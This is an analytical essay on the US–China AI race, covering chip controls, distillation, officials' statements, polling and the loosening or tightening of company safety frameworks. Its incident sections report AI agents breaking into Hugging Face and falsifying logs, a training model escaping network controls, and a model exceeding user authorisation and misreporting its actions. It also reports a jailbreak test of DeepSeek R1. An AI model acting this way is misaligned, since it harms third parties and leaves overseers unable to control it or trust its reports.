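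Copying makes the American lead depend less on chips. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, costs much less than discovering the same abilities independently. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models in a "malicious and targeted" way. Several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's cyber results may be weak because distillation copies some skills better than others. In October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, which might protect the lead more cheaply than chip controls do.

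If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. They could still catch up, but to overtake they would have to do the original work themselves, with far fewer chips. The accusation that they rely on distillation, to the extent it is true, therefore makes a slowdown look less dangerous, which people who want a larger lead before slowing down rarely consider.

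The weakest step is the claim that American developers would spend a longer lead on precautions, because no single company holds the national lead. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 topped its index for about a year after March 2023, but that the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Every model that has taken first place since GPT-4 has been American. A company that paused for seven months would therefore lose its position to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. Chip controls would not prevent that, so they could allow time for caution only alongside a law or an agreement that slowed all the American developers at once.

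The best argument for the controls is that such an agreement would be easier to reach if politicians felt that the lead was safe. People in Washington told Qian that stricter controls would make them more comfortable with slowing down. But she points out that many Americans still describe China as catching up or even winning, although evaluations have consistently shown it behind. A seven-month lead has not reassured them, so extending it to nine months may not either.

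A lead has one benefit that doesn't require anyone to slow down. AISI describes the months before an open model matches the closed ones as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Two more months would be useful to a bank or a power company. Supporters of a large lead hope for a bigger benefit, time to solve the alignment problem.

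Controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's system to Huawei's. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thinks Chinese companies' skill at fitting models to domestic hardware could weaken the effect of American restrictions. But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and Huawei's next chip is still far slower than Nvidia's. The controls probably leave China short of chips for several years but make it independent of American chips sooner. That is a better trade for the United States if AGI arrives within a few years, because the shortage matters more then. If AGI takes twenty years, the controls may have helped build a competitor that the United States can no longer restrain.

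The last objection is that controls make cooperation harder. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a policy that lengthens the lead can still raise the risk if it also increases enmity enough to outweigh the benefit of the longer lead. The Chinese government objected to the November rule, but Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days after its release, so new controls do not automatically end talks. The United States can even offer to suspend controls as part of a deal, as it did with the Affiliates Rule in 2025, but a control that it trades away no longer protects its lead.

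## What governments, companies and the public say about the race

On 20 November 2026, four days after the US government tightened its chip controls, Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" of China in AI. He called American AI laboratories "our shield" against foreign models, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). Officials can have reasons to talk about a race other than believing in one, and they seldom agree on the race's purpose.

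### What American officials want to win

The clearest American call for a race to AGI came in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability" (quoted in Rendall et al.). The commission only advises Congress, so its report is evidence of what some influential Americans wanted, not of what the government decided.

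The Trump administration's official AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, describes mostly a contest for customers and influence. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes its opening claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan also called for research on controlling AI systems and for government tests of frontier models, so the administration did not regard every precaution as a delay.

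Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, is concerned with a third race, to adopt AI in the military. When he ordered the armed forces to use AI in many of their systems, he said that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson take "alignment" to mean alignment between humans and AI. If they are right, Hegseth was unusually frank about the trade-off between speed and safety that safety researchers fear.

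Trump rarely says what winning the race would mean. On 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He answered that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports. He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). That is plausible for some risks, such as Chinese cyberattacks, which better American models could help stop. But hurrying to win makes it more likely that an American company loses control of its own model.

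In November Trump sounded more open to regulation. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he didn't mind guardrails and would work on them with the Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections, but that he opposed any rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position". He added that "China has no guardrails", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. That is false, since China has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to submit security assessments and register their algorithms since August 2023, although the assessments mostly concern banned content. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, then rejected "any form of globalist regulation", as Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports.

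Bessent, who helps run both AI policy and economic relations with China, has been the most explicit about how he ranks the dangers. In June he said that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Yet in a clip that Brookings played on its podcast, he says the Chinese are "trailing substantially". When an interviewer suggested that China was catching up fast, he dismissed the idea and pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model (Miami Herald, *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*).

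Someone can consistently believe that the United States has a large lead over China and that losing it would be a disaster. But together these beliefs justify speed whatever the evidence shows about the size of the lead. On this view, the United States must hurry to stay ahead if China is close, or to keep its advantage if China is far behind.

Politicians in both American parties also often describe AI as a race with China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind "everywhere". Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the contest, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from the office of Senator Jim Banks.

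The US government's actions only partly match these statements. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government focused only on the race would not have allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of them, but Trump could not have known that when he approved the sales. The most likely explanation is that the administration wants to beat China in AI but also wants export revenue and a trade deal, and does not always put the race first.

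### What Chinese officials say

China's main AI policy, "AI Plus", is about adding AI to existing industries and services. The State Council, China's cabinet, published the plan in August 2025. Its targets are for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, welfare, government and international cooperation, but sets no target for AGI.

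Chinese businesses and public services are doing roughly what the plan describes. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, report that China deploys more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, that it has 18 fully automated port terminals with 27 more under construction, and that 260 hospitals use DeepSeek's models. These figures are better evidence of China's priorities than a policy document, because robots and port terminals cost a lot of money, but they do not rule out a second, less visible priority.

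Abroad, Chinese leaders present China as the country that wants rules. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which says developers should ensure that AI always remains under human control. China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the US released *Winning the Race*. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and offered to help developing countries build their own AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

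Xi's audience in Shanghai included governments that cannot afford American models and might adopt free Chinese ones. China gives up little by calling for openness while its companies are behind and giving models away, and the call casts the United States as the country that refuses to share. China might speak differently if it were ahead. Xi may still be sincere about human control, since a ruling party that tolerates no rival at home has an obvious reason to dislike an AI that nobody can command. But the initiative contains no promise to develop AI slowly.

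At home Xi has used more competitive language. In 2018 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI was a strategic means of gaining the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China should mobilise the whole nation's resources for AI, rely on itself and focus on applications. David Edelman was probably thinking of language like this when he said that the idea of a race runs deeper in China than in the United States. But Xi described a race for technological independence and industrial strength, which a country can pursue without trying to build superintelligence.

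Translation makes Chinese statements harder to interpret. The phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which would include an ordinary chatbot. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo said China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Some people reading this in English took it as a decision to pursue AGI, though the Politburo may just have meant systems like ChatGPT. The word *kekong*, "controllable", is also ambiguous. In his April 2025 speech, Xi used it once for chips and software whose supply foreigners cannot cut off and once for AI that is safe and reliable, and only the latter use relates to losing control of AI.

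American statements also change when Chinese media report them. The South China Morning Post's headline described China getting ahead as *America's* biggest risk on AI. Guancha's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), a Chinese report of the same speech, called it the biggest risk of AI itself, and its headline also described Bessent as spouting nonsense. That headline conveys that the American government considers China more dangerous than the technology, which is close to what Bessent meant, but it also encourages readers to dismiss him.

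### Is China trying to build superintelligence?

The evidence that China is racing comes mainly from companies and scientists. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said for years that his goal is AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said that AGI was certain to arrive but was only a starting point, and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. He also promised to spend more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) that Alibaba had already committed to AI and cloud computing over three years. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they acknowledge in a footnote an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

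A Chinese scientist made a similar proposal more than a year before the American commission did. In March 2023 Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, urged the government to treat AGI as a new "two bombs, one satellite", the crash programme that gave Mao's China nuclear weapons and a space launch. Zhu sat on a political advisory body with no power to order such a programme, but his proposal shows that the idea of a national race to AGI was already circulating among well-connected Chinese people.

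This evidence strongly suggests that some people in China want to build superintelligence, but it does not show that the government has decided to. A company head who talks about superintelligence is also speaking to investors and engineers, as American company heads are, and Alibaba sells the computing power that customers would need if its head were right. Chan's distinction between founders focused on AGI and a government with other priorities fits both the speeches and the spending.

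The Chinese government's silence about AGI is weaker evidence than it looks. The United States kept the Manhattan Project secret until it dropped an atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for years. If Chinese leaders did think that superintelligence would bring world dominance, announcing a project to build it would be foolish. A secret project would still be hard to hide, because it would need a large share of a chip supply that is already short. Other Chinese companies would be unable to buy chips, and their new models would arrive late or not at all. But export controls have the same effects, so analysts would have to work out which was the cause.

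China's government probably has no crash programme for superintelligence, but several leading Chinese companies would build it if they could, and the government has not told them to stop. It might well support them if AGI began to look close, so even if China is not racing in 2026, that could change quickly.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Some critics think Americans are creating an arms race by claiming that one exists. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Law professors Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. In their account, companies and officials say there is a race, the government uses that claim to justify moving faster, and China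 sees the American effort as a threat and speeds up too, so each country takes the other's spending as proof that the race was real from the start.

There is plenty of evidence that American companies promote the story of a race with China. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Industry lobbyists told Congress that state-by-state AI laws would slow the country down in the race. But its promoters do not all want the same thing. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, the technology analyst Paul Triolo traces the chip controls partly to people worried about AI safety, who came to see restricting computing power as a way to make AI safer. The controls cost Nvidia, the industry's largest chip supplier, billions of dollars, so the story has not served only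 to enrich the industry.

Triolo also notes that in 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", but later supported winning it. Triolo regards this as a reversal, though Amodei may have concluded that he could not prevent the race he feared and that his own side had better win it. If so, his belief that a race is inevitable is sincere but also self-fulfilling.

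It is less certain that race talk speeds up AI development. Arbel and Tokson's own examples include the campaign for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, whose supporters ran advertisements warning against letting China "get the upper hand". In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Senators who had often talked about beating China voted against the industry when governors and child-safety groups objected. Race talk has probably made federal regulation less likely, but it is one influence among several, and the American companies are also competing with each other.

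The evidence that China responds to talk of a race is the weakest of all. The Chinese government published a plan for international governance within three days of the publication of *Winning the Race*, and the AI Plus plan within five weeks. It did not announce an AGI project, though this would have been a good occasion to do so if it were responding to such talk. Officials had been working on AI Plus since at least March 2024, so the plan was not a reply to the Americans, but they evidently saw no need to rewrite it as one.

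China does respond to American actions. Triolo notes that by May 2025 it had answered American controls by restricting exports of critical minerals. Guancha reports that in June 2026 China barred 46 American companies from government purchasing after the Pentagon labelled some Chinese technology companies as military. Chinese developers also react to American breakthroughs. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, which used a similar approach, four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that moving faster can help a rival catch up, because a successful product shows everyone which method works. But DeepSeek would have had a commercial reason to copy o1 even without political talk of a race.

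The argument that the race is self-fulfilling is more convincing when applied to chip controls, blacklists and new models than to speeches. A politician who stopped saying "race" but kept the controls would probably change little in Beijing. The rhetoric matters mostly at home, where it helps such measures pass and makes them harder to give up in negotiations.

### Should the United States care what China intends?

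People who favour racing can accept most of this and still argue that China's capabilities matter more than its aims. Leaders can change their minds in a week, while a data centre takes a year or more to build. Chips bought to run hospital software can also train a frontier model. On this view, the American government should prepare for what China could do if it changed course, and relying on speeches about human control would be reckless. Some dangers also don't depend on a race, or on whether Chinese leaders want superintelligence. According to Cyprus Mail's *Trump and Xi agreed that military AI decisions ‘should involve humans’* (2026), Bessent complains about Chinese models that attackers already use against American targets.

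This is a good reason to watch Chinese chip supplies closely and strengthen American defences, but a weaker reason to rush. China is several months behind and has far less computing power, so an American government that looked only at capabilities would conclude that it had some time. If both governments assume the worst about each other because intentions can change, they will create a security dilemma.

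China's aims matter most when the United States is deciding whether to slow down. If Chinese leaders mainly want AI in factories, they lose little by agreeing to limits on superintelligence and have little reason to cheat. If they secretly want to build superintelligence first, an agreement without inspections could let them pull ahead while the United States holds back. Statements cannot settle which is true, but proposing a specific, checkable limit that leaves factories alone can help. If a government says it wants human control over AI but refuses such a limit, the refusal is better evidence of its aims than its speeches. Trump and Xi have not yet tested each other this way. Their understanding in November that humans should take part in major military decisions appears in no written statement, according to VOA, and the public account of it comes from Bessent.

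### What the public thinks

American voters are less keen on a race than their politicians. In the spring of 2025 Gallup asked some 3,000 American adults to choose between two priorities for the government, and 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Another 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The question did not mention China, but politicians usually present the choice as one between safety rules and staying ahead of China. A question worded that way would probably have produced a closer result.

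Americans who oppose AI projects are often worried about everyday concerns rather than superintelligence. Guancha, citing the South China Morning Post, reports strong opposition to data centres in several American polls, mainly over jobs, safety, water use and electricity prices. Politicians could address most of these complaints without slowing frontier AI, for example by moving data centres or making their owners pay for new power lines.

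Chinese people are much more positive about AI than Americans. Klaassen and McDonald cite a survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Edelman questioned roughly 1,150 people in each country in late 2024. In spring 2024, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", and 83% agreed in China, compared with 39% in the United States. Both companies polled online, which in China tends to over-represent educated people in cities, and some Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. These problems could explain part of a 40-point gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

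Neither question asked how fast AI should develop or whether China should cooperate with the United States. Someone who trusts AI may want more of it quickly, or may trust it because they expect the government to regulate it. A survey of students at elite Chinese universities, which Klaassen and McDonald also cite, is more relevant. The students ranked misaligned AI last among threats to humanity's survival, far behind nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Many of China's future officials and engineers will come from universities like these. If these students keep that view, Chinese leaders will face little pressure at home to slow down for safety, and American negotiators will have to persuade those leaders that the danger is real before asking for concessions.

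## What happened to safety rules under competition

If rivalry makes AI less safe, we would expect companies and governments to loosen their safety rules as competition grows. Several did between 2023 and early 2026, but they rarely named China in their explanations. After a serious incident in July 2026, American AI companies became more careful in some ways, even though they had as many rivals as before.

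| Decision | Date | Effect | Main reason given | Rival named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China softens its draft rules for chatbots | July 2023 | Looser | Support for the industry | None |
| OpenAI lets itself adjust safeguards if a competitor is careless | April 2025 | Looser | Competitors' conduct | Other developers, no country |
| Trump orders court challenges to state AI laws | December 2025 | Looser | American supremacy in AI | "Adversaries" |
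| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | February 2026 | Looser | Competitors might not pause | Other developers, no country |
| OpenAI pauses some training | July to September 2026 | Stricter | Incidents and hacking ability | None |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Stricter | Poor results in safety tests | None |
| Six companies sign the White House Accord | September 2026 | Stricter | Safety and public trust | None |

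### How companies made room for competitors

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first company safety framework, a developer's own rules on which dangerous abilities require which safeguards. Anthropic wrote that its rules "implicitly" required it to pause training if its models outran its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer). A footnote contained an exception, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it applied whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

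OpenAI adopted a similar exception on 15 April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

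OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than a careless competitor is weak. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and the competitor's block half. OpenAI could weaken its own to 60% and still keep the promise. The promise about overall risk is a better restraint, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has kept that promise. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception, and The Decoder noted that it followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. If those reports were right, the shorter reviews matter more than the exception, because they affected models that people were already using.

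On 24 February 2026 Anthropic completely dropped its pledge to pause. In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet. The policy now separates the safeguards Anthropic will maintain whatever others do from a more demanding list it recommends to the whole industry.

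Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could do, or greatly speed up, the work of the best research teams in fields such as weapons or AI. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

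Neither situation is likely to arise soon. Leads among the American companies usually last a few months at most, and a single careless laboratory in either country would release Anthropic from the second promise. If Anthropic had four such competitors, each with an independent 70% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four would meet it would be about 24% (0.7⁴). Anthropic is behaving like a player in a stag hunt who will be careful if everyone else is, but who needs proof from each of them.

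Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. Its staff often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold, and the "anti-regulatory political climate" made government help unlikely. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It didn't name China in any of these explanations.

Anthropic had planned to protect its future models against theft by state-backed hackers, but it moved that standard from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. A company worried mainly about a Chinese competitor would be expected to do the opposite and make theft harder. Anthropic says no company can achieve the strongest protection without government help. That is plausible, but without that protection, hackers might steal a model that the company had hurried to build.

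Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, initially disliked Anthropic's new policy but came to see it more favourably, partly because Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on the risks of its models. They also think the old pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since an admission could have forced a costly pause, and they doubt the company would ever have paused. Their main worry is that other companies, many of which had copied Anthropic's framework, will copy the retreat but not the new reports.

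### The July 2026 incident and the pauses

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. OpenAI brought in outside investigators (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic then looked for similar problems and found that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Meta later disclosed an incident as well.

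OpenAI immediately stopped research in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The 2025 framework requires strong safeguards for a model at that level even during development, so the same framework that made allowances for careless competitors also gave OpenAI a reason to slow down. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) calls this possibly the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of the delay.

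OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to the company's research from these precautions. It puts the computing power needed to monitor its models at roughly 20% of what the models themselves use. A company with a fixed amount of computing power would therefore have about 17% less for running its models (1 − 1/1.2).

On 20 September a model in training got around OpenAI's network controls and gained limited access to the internet. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report of OpenAI's account. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

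At about the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements were slowing its releases.

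These decisions are evidence against the strongest version of the race-to-the-bottom argument, which holds that nobody can slow down unless their rivals do. OpenAI announced its first pause even though Anthropic had just insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the end of August, Anthropic announced a pause in some of its own riskier training.

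But OpenAI's two pauses lasted only 25 days in total, though it held back some larger training runs for longer. That is about 12% of Epoch AI's average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models, but more than a quarter of the longest lead any American model has held since GPT-4's. OpenAI therefore risked more against its American competitors than the United States risked against China. Neither risk was large enough to show what a company would do if safety required a year's delay.

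OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Business customers are unlikely to buy an agent that breaks into other companies' systems, and another incident could have brought lawsuits. This makes the pauses weaker evidence of good intentions, and suggests that companies will guard more readily against visible, embarrassing failures than against dangers that have not yet appeared.

Competitors' progress can also be a reason for more caution. Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said part of the urgency came from the need to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A company that expects others to build dangerous hacking models needs better defences against them, regardless of how it handles its own models.

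### State laws and the White House Accord

President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety soon after taking office in January 2025, calling its requirements "onerous". Senator Ted Cruz, chair of the commerce committee, said that year that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that the country was in a race with adversaries for supremacy.

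The fear of losing to China has done more to block federal rules than state ones. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act just over a week after Trump's order, and Illinois has since added SB 315.

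But the state laws may not prevent another retreat like Anthropic's. California's SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification. Anthropic had also written a separate document to meet its legal duties, so it could loosen its voluntary policy without changing the legal one. OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its duties under laws such as the EU's AI Act. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for one that spends billions on computing power.

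The Trump administration chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of protection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use;
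- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports.

One of the internal controls is meant to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models had done in the preceding months. The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

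On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting, as CNA (2026) reports. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

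These dates, including the December 31 deadline for hiring an auditor, make the Accord easier to check than most voluntary promises. The quality of the audits is harder to judge. The companies choose and pay their own auditors, and standards for this kind of audit are still at an early stage. An auditor who finds a serious fault can report it to the board but can't stop a release.

### Rules and testing in China

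China regulates chatbots more heavily than the US government does, but its rules mainly target the content they produce. Its final rules on generative AI, published in July 2023, were softer than the draft. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the government removed a general requirement for advance licences and an unrealistic demand that all output be true. It kept the security assessments and a duty to uphold "core socialist values".

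The final rules also cover only services offered to the public. A Chinese company can train a model and use it internally without meeting them, and the American incidents of 2026 occurred during training and internal testing. A Chinese laboratory whose agents escaped during a test would still be subject to China's cybersecurity laws, but the chatbot rules would not have required it to take precautions beforehand.

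A technical standard issued in February 2024 requires developers to write at least 2,000 test questions for the official assessments. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Most of the listed risks concern banned political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial offences, so a model could pass and still help someone write a computer virus.

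In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, tested a version of DeepSeek's R1 using a common trick for getting around safeguards. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models in the comparison complied with 8%. CAISI has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but a biased choice of questions would not easily explain a gap this wide.

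In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry association. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them and be more open about risks. Zhipu had also signed the international commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025 and rated the model's safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested Chinese and American models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. But by the end of 2025 no major Chinese developer had published a framework stating which abilities would make it stop. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so users can remove their safeguards.

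Safety grades differ more among American companies than between the two countries. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded eight developers on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+. The three Chinese companies got a D or D−, as did Meta and xAI. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and gives credit for published documents, which favours companies that write a lot about safety.

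### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the phrase "mutually assured deregulation" for countries dropping safety rules to get ahead and all ending up more vulnerable. The phrase is a play on mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff. He rejects three assumptions he attributes to people who want to sacrifice regulation for speed: that a lead gained this way will last, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that the extra speed makes the country safer overall.

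As evidence that leads don't last, Abiri cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But such percentages depend heavily on how hard the tests are, and the American lead has not disappeared when measured in months. Abiri is right that each American advance soon reaches China, but a country can stay seven months ahead for years. His argument works better against the claim that a little extra speed would turn this lead into permanent dominance.

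Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental rules, including a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness. OpenAI's experience in 2026 is more relevant, and it shows that serious precautions take time and computing power. But the loss looks small beside the American advantage in computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, if OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with 17% less computing power, it would still have used more than 13 times as much as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. Publishing a framework, which is most of what California requires, takes far less time and computing power.

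Abiri's most convincing argument is that speed without rules can make a country less safe. He considers the dangers of cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, biological weapons after that, and loss of control over AGI in the long term. The Hugging Face incident supports him on cyberattacks, since an American company's agents attacked another American company without China's involvement. His argument about biological weapons and AGI is still mostly a forecast. Staying ahead may still help the United States against some dangers, such as Chinese cyberattacks. But that is a reason to oppose only rules that would make the country lose its lead, and no American law in force comes close to doing that.

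So far the deregulation has been mostly American and mostly federal, so the claim that it is mutual is the least supported part of Abiri's argument. China did not follow when Washington loosened its rules in 2025. It began requiring labels on AI-generated content that September and added AI to its cybersecurity law from January 2026. China's main loosening came in 2023, when President Biden was adding safety requirements in the United States. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor whom Abiri cites, thinks China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage. But the Chinese government could want strong AI companies for economic reasons rather than because of the rivalry, and Abiri concedes that the evidence about its motives is circumstantial.

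### Why it is hard to say what caused each change

Competition among American companies is enough to explain why OpenAI introduced its exception for careless competitors and why Anthropic widened its own. Anthropic made its change in October 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 existed, when its nearest competitors were all American. OpenAI made its change less than three months after R1's release, so it could have been responding to China. Domestic competition also explains why the companies wrote about "developers" and not countries.

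Companies have often cited China when asking for fewer rules. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could weaken national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Relief from state laws would have saved both companies money even if China had no AI industry. Abiri also cites notes Mark Zuckerberg prepared for a 2018 Senate hearing, in which he planned to say that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The argument was therefore useful to technology companies long before the present race, on an issue unrelated to AI safety.

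A company can also change its position on regulation when competition from China has not changed. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported a federal framework with consistent safety requirements and said that companies should not wait for it before improving their safeguards, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. China was still a close competitor, and Trump had just rejected a slowdown. The Hugging Face incident is the obvious reason for the shift. But a federal law might also replace the state laws OpenAI had complained about, so its support could be partly self-interested.

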